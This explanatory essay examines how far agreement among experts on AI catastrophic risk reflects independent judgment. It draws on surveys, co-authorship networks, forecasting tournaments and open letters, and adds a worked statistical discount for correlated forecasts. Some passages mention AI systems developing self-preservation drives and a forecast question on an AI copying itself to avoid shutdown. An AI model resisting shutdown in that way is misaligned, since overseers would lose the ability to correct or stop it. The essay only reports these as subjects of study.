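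Field found two clusters of answers. Respondents in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Respondents in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

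| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

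The safety researchers' near-unanimity about the off switch is weaker evidence than it appears. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they seem to come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also been on the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's study.

Respondents who accepted one objection to worrying about AI also tended to accept others. For example, those who thought advanced AI was a long way off tended to think people would be able to switch it off. If different sceptics held these views for separate reasons, a mistake about one would not undermine the other. Because the same people tended to hold both, the views may have a common source, such as the habit of thinking of AI as ordinary software. The worried respondents' beliefs also tended to go together.

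Respondents' familiarity with AI safety was uneven. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. It is central to many arguments for AI risk, but 63% of respondents, and 70% of the academics, had never heard of it or knew only the name. 21% said they knew it well or fairly well; the paper's abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it. Safety researchers knew somewhat less than other respondents about the more technical parts of machine learning.

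People who knew the idea were less likely to think that others overstate the risks, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it.

Field's experiment gives his explanation little support. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news story. The changes in opinion were too small to distinguish from chance. But one short passage is a weak test, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey.

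Even so, the familiarity figures affect how much weight a sceptical majority deserves. A researcher who has never heard an argument can't have found a fault in it. If she has good reasons of her own to think AI is safe, her opinion is evidence about AI, but not an assessment of the argument.

### Who writes papers with whom

Records of who has worked together are easier to collect than experts' admissions that they defer to others. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compared research on AI safety (control and catastrophic risk) with research on AI ethics (present harms such as biased decisions). They classified 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and mapped which researchers had written together.

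Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, either AI safety or AI ethics. Safety and ethics researchers were also harder to connect through chains of co-authors than chance would predict. Five steps linked 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random.

They also stress that a small elite connects the two fields, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from who works on safety or ethics. The divide is also less complete than 83.1% suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work with keywords from both fields.

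If AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together, a conclusion that both groups reach deserves more weight than one that only safety researchers reach. They often disagree about existential risk. Some ethics researchers argue that worrying about it diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. That objection is about how much priority the risk should get, and someone could hold it whether the risk was 1% or 20%.

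Co-authorship is a poor measure of whether experts' views are independent, because two people who have never met may have learned the case for AI risk from the same book. Roytburg and Miller trace the safety field to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Thousands of people have read their work without writing a paper with either of them. Roytburg and Miller chose not to use citations because citations are a noisy sign of influence, and they acknowledge that their method misses what people absorb by reading. Their data also excludes preprints and forum posts, where much of the argument about AI risk first appeared.

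### Eight weeks of argument

If worried and sceptical experts differed only because they had heard different arguments, long discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice. In its 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views.

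The second attempt, in April and May 2023, dealt only with AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

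| | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 specialists | 9 superforecasters, 2 specialists |
| Median time spent | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| Median risk by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median risk by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Median chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Median year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
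| Median chance that AI does severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The debate contributed little to the small convergence. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. One of the best test questions the groups found was whether evaluators would discover, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

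Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, also traces disputes over existential risk to different assumptions about cause and effect.

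These starting points are like the assumptions shared by the two mechanics who trained in the same garage. A tenth superforecaster who also expected change to be slow would probably have given a very low number too, and that forecast would have added little information to the first nine.

Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the specialists who made up the worried group. People naturally recommend experts whose work they respect, so the group's median of 25% partly reflects the recommenders' own judgment.

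Participants in both groups said that one of the most informative things they could learn was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that trusted peers would change their minds only if surprising new evidence had come to light. In that case, the first peer to change her mind provides useful evidence. But if ten others then follow her in a cascade, and she takes their agreement as confirmation, she is treating an echo of her own view as new evidence.

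The failure to persuade is weak evidence about who is right, because experts rarely change their minds in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had taken part in them whether either side had shifted its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. If a sound argument would persuade 10% of committed opponents in eight weeks and an unsound one would persuade 5%, then one opponent remaining unpersuaded lowers the odds that the argument is sound by only about 5%.

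### Agreement as a condition of entry

Almost everyone who works on preventing AI catastrophe thinks it is possible, since people who don't would be unlikely to take the job. If people join a field because they accept its central claim, its members will agree whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement is 1. A customer who phones a builder's references has the same problem if the builder chose them because they would praise his work.

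The informative figure is the share of people who accepted the claim after examining it. Suppose a sound argument convinces 40% of careful readers and a flawed one convinces 10%. Each reader who accepts the argument multiplies the odds that it is sound by 4, and each who rejects it multiplies them by 2/3. Suppose also that 100 people accept the argument and start a research field. If readers judge independently, the field's existence is evidence for the argument only if fewer than about 440 people examined the argument. If 1,000 people examined it and only those 100 accepted it, that is strong evidence that the argument is flawed.

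People who stop believing the claim also tend to leave the field, which keeps it unanimous. An outsider would therefore want to count former members as well as people who looked into the subject once and went back to other work, but nobody keeps a list of either group.

The available substitutes give conflicting evidence. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave risk estimates as high as other respondents' or somewhat higher. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament are useful because they had qualified by forecasting well on other subjects. They examined the argument for AI risk for months and remained unconvinced, which by this test counts against it. But if they all start from the same view of how the world changes, each one's opinion should count for less than an independent opinion would.

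Newcomers and experts responded differently to an event on AI risk at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, then had a longer conversation with a physicist who raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which the two of them wrote, reports that nine of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

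Ten experts are too few to show much, and all of them had chosen to attend. But the result is a reason for caution about counting converts as independent evidence. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 moved upwards after hearing the same talk. If the talk contained a mistake that newcomers could not detect, it would have misled most of them at once.

### The same test for sceptics

Sceptics also select themselves, because a programmer who thinks advanced AI may kill everyone is less likely to take a job building it and more likely to resign. Suppose 30 of 100 candidates for such jobs are worried, and half of the worried ones go elsewhere. The worried share falls from 30% to 18% (15 of 85), although nobody has changed their mind. Those who stay also have salaries and reputations that depend on AI being worth building. Safety researchers have a stake too, since there would be no reason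 to employ them if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

Training can also give sceptics a shared blind spot. Field draws on the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between two approaches to AI safety. Engineers start from problems in existing systems and ask which might get worse, while philosophers start from imagined, highly capable systems. Because engineers share an approach, they will all be right if AI develops gradually, but they will all miss a new kind of problem if it appears only at high levels of ability.

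The sceptical side also has opinion leaders. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts the risk of catastrophe below 1%, and people who repeat this on his authority add as little evidence about the risk as people who repeat Yudkowsky's warnings on his. If followers of either man chose him carefully, though, their choice could still be evidence that he is worth following.

Some people form their opinions by rejecting whatever a particular authority says. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* calls this "anti-deference". The worry is that when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that current methods can lead to human-level AI, people in the safety community may become more confident that it is near. Someone who always believes the opposite of Marcus depends on him as much as someone who always agrees with him, because anyone who knew his view could predict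 theirs. A sceptic who dismisses a danger because effective altruists believe in it depends on them in the same way.

### Signatures

Open letters gather many famous names, but they are a poor way to count independent judgments. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

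Everyone who signed the letter read the same sentence, and later signers could see who had signed before them. The letter also doesn't list people who read it and declined to sign. In a field of 20,000 researchers, 400 signatures could mean that only 2% of the field agrees and all of them signed, or that 80% agrees and one in forty of them signed.

Pollsters have since asked people whether they agree or disagree with the same sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. At the Harvard event in 2026, 93% of the audience agreed before the talk and 96% afterwards. The large differences between these groups partly reflect who chose to attend and when the poll took place, but they also suggest that a list of only people who agree reveals little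 about what others think.

A signature also doesn't show how worried the signer is. In the structured debates, one sceptic wrote that fellow sceptics would regard a 1% risk as high. Someone with that view could sign the 2023 sentence alongside the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%. They would be agreeing on a priority, and it would be a mistake to count both signatures as support for Yampolskiy's figure.

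Some signatures are still informative. The 2023 letter made it hard to claim that no leading AI researcher took the risk seriously. A signature is the strongest evidence when the signer would probably have refused if the claim were false. An executive's signature is therefore better evidence if she expects the letter to bring stricter rules for her company than if she thinks it will make her products sound powerful, which would give her a reason to sign whether or not the claim is true.

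### Checking the same argument

Worried experts can reply that they are not followers. They read an argument, looked for mistakes and found none, and it should not matter that they all read the same one. Mathematicians who accept a theorem after checking its proof aren't deferring to whoever proved it. In the discussion below the forum post on reporting timelines, its author likewise says that deference means adopting a view because of who holds it, and that being persuaded by an argument is different.

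This reply is right that a checker who would have caught an error adds evidence, even if she could never have produced the argument herself. But it covers only errors she could have caught. Suppose that careful readers always accept a sound argument. Suppose also that half of flawed arguments contain a mistake that each reader independently spots 80% of the time, and the other half contain one that nobody with their training would notice. The first reader's acceptance then multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 1.67, and a second acceptance raises the combined factor to 1.92. More readers with the same training can't raise it above 2.

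A reader from another field might notice something that AI risk experts all missed, so her opinion may be more informative than those of a hundred such experts. But she may also reject a sound argument because its style is unfamiliar. The sceptics in the debates distrusted long theoretical arguments in general, so their refusal to accept the argument for AI risk is less informative.

The case for AI risk is also harder to check than a proof, which contains everything needed to judge it. An argument about future AI may be persuasive because it leaves out considerations on the other side. One commenter in the same discussion suspects that much of what people take for technical evidence is "disguised testimonial evidence". When a friend explains why AI is ten years away, the listener may feel convinced by the technical reasons, although she is relying on the friend to have picked the right ones.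 She should ask whether the friend would have mentioned the counterarguments, and how she came to be talking to this friend.

### Saying whose view it is

The forum's own remedy is for people who have not formed a view to name the person they defer to, and for anyone who asks for a forecast to also ask where it came from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* gives some model answers. One speaker has spent half an hour putting her own numbers into Cotra's method and got 2030, but can't vouch for the method's assumptions. Another just follows Cotra, who seems to have thought about the question most. A third has no view and doesn't know whom to follow.

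In 2018, more than a dozen people told a commenter that AI was about to pass a certain threshold, because many smart people they trusted were saying so. When the commenter asked a couple of them where they had heard it, they named other smart people and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen opinions therefore amounted to little more than one independent source. The prediction came true about a year later, but if Hassabis had been wrong, the dozen could not have corrected him.

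People with a view of their own, which forum users call an independent impression, can report it separately from the view they hold after listening to others. If Petra's colleagues had kept reporting their first estimates of how long the tunnel would take, she would not have mistaken her own error for theirs. Each engineer could still have acted on the better, combined estimate.

Separating an expert's own impression from her deference to others is harder for AI risk than for a tunnel. One commenter finds that the two blend over time, and someone who has spent years among worried or sceptical colleagues may no longer know what she would have thought alone. If she formed her impression from arguments that those colleagues selected, it is not statistically independent, however honestly she reports it.

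Disclosure also helps only if listeners know how to use it. In the same thread, a commenter proposed testing how forum users respond to other people's forecasts, and suggested that ideally they would multiply their own odds by the other person's. This is the basic rule of Easwaran and colleagues. The commenter recommended it for people who had not yet seen any evidence on the claim, but few forum users are in that position. Someone who has already moved towards Cotra's date should not change their odds again when three friends repeat the date and name Cotra as their source.

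So far, people who know the norm have used it in conversation, but a survey could apply it on a larger scale. Each respondent could give an independent impression, a final estimate and the names of up to three people who influenced that estimate. The researchers could then see how much the average changes when they treat everyone who named the same person as a single respondent.

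## A worked discount for AI risk estimates

If a survey recorded whom its respondents relied on, researchers could sort the respondents into clusters and estimate how much their agreement is worth. The calculation below does this for 90 invented experts. Every number in it is illustrative unless it comes from a named source.

The experts form three clusters of 30, which might be safety researchers, employees of leading AI companies and academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at leading AI companies. In this example, all 90 experts are equally accurate, and two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.6 if they are in the same cluster and 0.2 if not.

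### Ninety experts worth three

Suppose the experts forecast the year an AI system will first be able to run a small company unaided. Each is typically off by 10 years, which is an error variance of 100. A correlation of 0.2 between clusters means all 90 experts share an error with a variance of 20. Members of the same cluster share a further error with a variance of 40, and the remaining variance of 40 comes from errors specific to each expert.

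| Part of the error | Variance for one expert | Variance in the panel's average |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by everyone | 20 | 20 |
| Shared within a cluster | 40 | 40/3 = 13.3 |
| Private | 40 | 40/90 = 0.4 |
| Total | 100 | 33.8 |

The panel is therefore worth 100/33.8, or about 3 independent experts. With k clusters of m experts, a correlation of ρ_w within clusters and ρ_b between them, the same steps give

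n* = km / (1 + (m−1)ρ_w + (k−1)mρ_b)

which here is 90/(1 + 17.4 + 12) = 2.96. This is the earlier formula for n* with the average correlation between pairs, 0.33, in place of ρ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's "design effect" of 1965, which survey statisticians use when respondents come in groups.

The three clusters are worth three independent experts only by coincidence. Members of a cluster are not perfectly correlated, which raises the number, and the clusters are not independent of each other, which lowers it. With these correlations, the two effects almost cancel.

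Doubling every cluster to 60 experts raises n* from 2.96 to 2.98, and adding more members could never raise it above 3. A fourth cluster raises that ceiling to 3.3. Even an unlimited number of clusters would be worth only 5 independent experts, because everyone would still share the same error.

Language models would be the cheapest fourth cluster to add, but they may not be accurate enough. Spiro gives the best model an error score of 0.161, compared with 0.084 for a community of human forecasters (lower is better). This exaggerates the gap between individuals because it compares a single model with a crowd. But if the new cluster's members had twice the error variance of the other experts and the same correlations, the ceiling would rise only from 3 to 3.02, even with the best weights.

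One expert whose errors are unrelated to anyone else's adds much more. With the best weights, she raises n* from 2.96 to 3.96, but she must get 25% of the total weight. In a simple average of all 91 experts, n* rises only to 3.03.

Clusters of unequal size also need weights. If the 90 experts were split 60, 20 and 10, a simple average would be worth 2.5 independent experts. Averaging within each cluster and then averaging the three results would bring that back to 2.9.

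Which kind of expert to add depends on the size of the panel. According to *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, the most accurate type of forecaster should be in the majority in a small group, but in a large group the majority should be the type whose members' errors vary together least. For example, suppose experts of one type are typically off by 8 years and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, while experts of another type are typically off by 10 years and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. One expert of the first type is typically more accurate than one of the second, but the average of a very large panel would typically be off by 7.2 years if everyone were of the first type and by 5.5 years if everyone were of the second.

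The next table shows n* for the original panel with different correlations.

| Correlation within clusters | Between clusters: 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The correlation between clusters matters about twice as much as the correlation within them, because each expert has 60 colleagues in other clusters and only 29 in her own. It is also easier to overlook. Someone who notices the three clusters but assumes they are independent of each other would value the panel at 4.9 independent experts rather than 3.

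### Widening a date

Suppose the panel's average forecast is 2040. If the experts were independent, that average would typically be off by about 1 year. With an n* of 2.96, the typical error is 10/√2.96, or 5.8 years. If the errors follow a bell curve, the range with a 90% chance of containing the true date widens from 2038–2042 to 2030–2050. The central estimate stays at 2040 because dependence is not a reason to expect the capability sooner or later.

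The typical error of the average ranges from 3.7 to 7.3 years across the table of correlations, so someone who picks the wrong cell will still be much closer to the truth than someone who assumes independence.

She also needs to know how accurate each expert is, and as with the tunnel engineers, she can't learn this from the spread of the answers. The spread would typically be about 8 years, not 10, and it leaves out the shared error, which makes up 59% of the variance left in the panel's average. Past forecasts of the same kind would help, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts have no track record on AGI. The 10-year figure is therefore as much a guess as the correlations.

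A bell curve is not ideal for forecasting when a capability will arrive, because it gives some probability to dates that have already passed. An onlooker can instead measure errors as multiples of the waiting time. The panel forecasts a wait of 14 years from 2026. If each expert's forecast is typically wrong by a factor of 2, and the panel's by a factor of 1.5, the 90% range becomes 7 to 27 years, or 2033 to 2053. Most of the added uncertainty is now on the late side.

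If experts have a known bias in one direction, the onlooker should shift the estimated date as well as widen the range. For AI, there is evidence of bias in both directions. The same review describes a "moving horizon" bias, found in a limited set of past predictions, in which forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. Forecasters who did this in the last century expected AGI too early.

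Recent forecasts on narrower questions erred in the opposite direction. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed. Moving the panel's date earlier on this basis requires assuming that experts also underestimate AI progress toward running a company.

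### Why a probability needs a different model

Now suppose all 90 experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Reporting this as 10% plus or minus a margin based on n* would be a mistake, because the right answer also depends on the experts' starting probabilities and how much of their evidence they shared, as it did for the two experts who went from 10% to 30%.

In the next table, all the experts started with the same probability, the onlooker adopts it, and the members of each cluster share all their evidence and interpret it correctly. "Half shared" means that half the strength of each cluster's evidence, measured as before, is common to all three clusters.

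| Experts' starting probability | All evidence shared | Half shared | Each cluster's evidence separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 38% | 77% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 4.7% | 2.1% |

If they started at 2%, the evidence that brought them to 10% multiplied the odds by 49/9, or about 5.4. If all three clusters relied on the same evidence, it counts once and the probability is 10%, however many people report it. If each cluster had its own conditionally independent evidence, it counts three times and the probability is 77%. If all 90 experts had separate evidence, catastrophe would be practically certain, which is a good reason to reject that assumption.

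If the experts started at 20%, their evidence was reassuring, and three separate bodies of it reduce the probability to 2.1%. A survey that reports only the final 10% cannot distinguish these cases. The effective number of experts can't either, since an n* of 3 does not mean there are three bodies of evidence.

Satopää and colleagues say that zero overlap and complete overlap are both unrealistic except in very narrow circumstances. But the case for AI risk consists largely of published arguments and public test results that any expert could have read, so the truth is probably nearer the column where the clusters share everything. The exception would be a cluster with information nobody else has, such as company employees who have seen unreleased systems.

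In practice, the experts' estimates would vary rather than all being 10%. Portfolio reports that 26% of respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey gave the worst outcomes a probability of at least 25%. Some of that variation is random error, which can be reduced by averaging estimates within each cluster before combining the clusters' evidence. But averaging would also dilute any variation that comes from experts having different evidence, as some of it may.

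A decision-maker needs a single probability. Suppose that, after seeing the experts' answers, she is 80% sure that they share all their evidence, in which case the probability is 10%. Otherwise, she believes that they started at 2% and share half their evidence, in which case it is 38%. Her overall probability should be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 38%, or about 16%.

### Misusing the discount

People most readily suspect dependence among experts they disagree with. Suppose one cluster of 30 experts expects the company-running AI in 2032, another cluster of 30 expects it in 2050, and both have an internal correlation of 0.6. The two clusters deserve equal weight, so the combined estimate is 2041. An onlooker who discounts only the first cluster counts it as 1.6 experts and the second as 30, and arrives at 2049. Nearly all of that eight-year shift comes from her choice of which cluster to suspect. She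 can fairly apply different discounts, since one cluster may be more dependent than the other, but she has to examine both in the same way.

The onlooker can also easily discount twice for the same cause. Suppose she calculates that the panel is worth 3 experts, then learns that many members of each cluster defer to one person, and halves the number to 1.5. This raises the typical error of the average from 5.8 years to 8.2. But if the correlation of 0.6 came from the experts' actual errors, it already includes the effects of deference, as well as common training and reading. The second discount would be right only if she had chosen 0.6 to account for some other cause, such as shared data. Correcting for who answered the survey is a separate adjustment, because who answers can shift the average without making anyone's errors more correlated.

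The third mistake is to treat a discounted consensus as evidence for the opposite view. Even if 90 warnings are worth only one, they still support the consensus. Suppose the onlooker's own estimate is 2060, she is as accurate as each expert, and her errors are unrelated to theirs. She should give the panel 75% of the weight and move to 2045. If all 90 experts were exact copies of one another, she should still move halfway, to 2050, and no amount of copying would justify a date later than 2060.

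Someone who had counted 90 expert opinions as independent should become less confident on learning that they were worth only three independent ones. This corrects her mistake, but it should not leave her further from the experts' view than she was before she heard it. Moving further away would require a reason beyond dependence, such as knowing that experts are more likely to agree when they are wrong, as with the shops that buy fake reviews.

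### Replacing the assumed numbers

Forecasts whose outcomes are now known would be the best source for both correlations. In a simple method from Diebold and colleagues, researchers multiply each pair of forecasters' errors on each question and average the results. They then average over all pairs and divide by the forecasters' average squared error to get the correlation. Doing this separately for pairs in the same cluster and pairs in different clusters would give ρ_w and ρ_b respectively, provided the researchers first put errors in dollars, dates and percentages on a common scale.

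For US professional forecasters, the method gives correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. An unlimited number of such economists would be worth about 1.2 independent forecasters on growth and 1.5 to 1.7 on inflation. The invented panel's average correlation of 0.33 assumes more independence than these economists show. The economists' correlations partly reflect surprises that nobody could have foreseen, but anyone who wants to know when something will happen has to allow for those too.

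For AI, the data are much thinner. Diebold and colleagues had more than 200 quarters of forecasts, and their correlation estimate for next-quarter inflation still has a standard error of 0.08. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers only the 38 of 172 questions from its 2022 tournament that have been settled so far. Superforecasters and domain experts often erred in the same direction, on AI and other topics. Superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon dioxide to be captured from the air than was. This suggests that errors are correlated between clusters as well as within them, though a handful of surprises is too few to estimate the correlation reliably.

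Short-term questions may also be a poor guide to long-term ones. In Diebold and colleagues' data, the correlations are similar for forecasts one quarter and four quarters ahead, but AI forecasts cover decades. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of existential risk. So far, short-term records may help show how dependent the two sides are, but they don't show which side to believe.

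With enough outcomes, someone could learn how to combine the experts' judgments without estimating the correlations between them. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that does this for repeated decisions, such as choosing treatments for a series of patients. It often does better than the best single expert, and can use advice from experts who do worse than chance. But it learns from the result of each decision, so it can't be trained to combine estimates of extinction risk.

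Records of deference would also let researchers undo some of the dependence. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models experts who see some colleagues' forecasts before giving their own. Suppose Nora, Omar and Lea make equally accurate, independent estimates, but Nora reports the average of hers and Omar's. A simple average of the three reports gives Omar's estimate half the weight and is worth only 2.6 independent estimates. Anyone who knows what Nora did can double her report and subtract Omar's to recover her original estimate, and then has all three independent estimates.

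Researchers would not have to correct for the experts' discussion if they collected estimates before it began. The Delphi method, in which experts rate risks anonymously, read one another's reasoning and then revise, produces such estimates in its first round. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study of this kind that MIT researchers ran with 272 experts in late 2025. The final answers may be better, since experts can learn from each other's reasons, but any added agreement between rounds is not further evidence. Even first-round answers, like the forum users' independent impressions, reflect what experts have already read and heard from colleagues.
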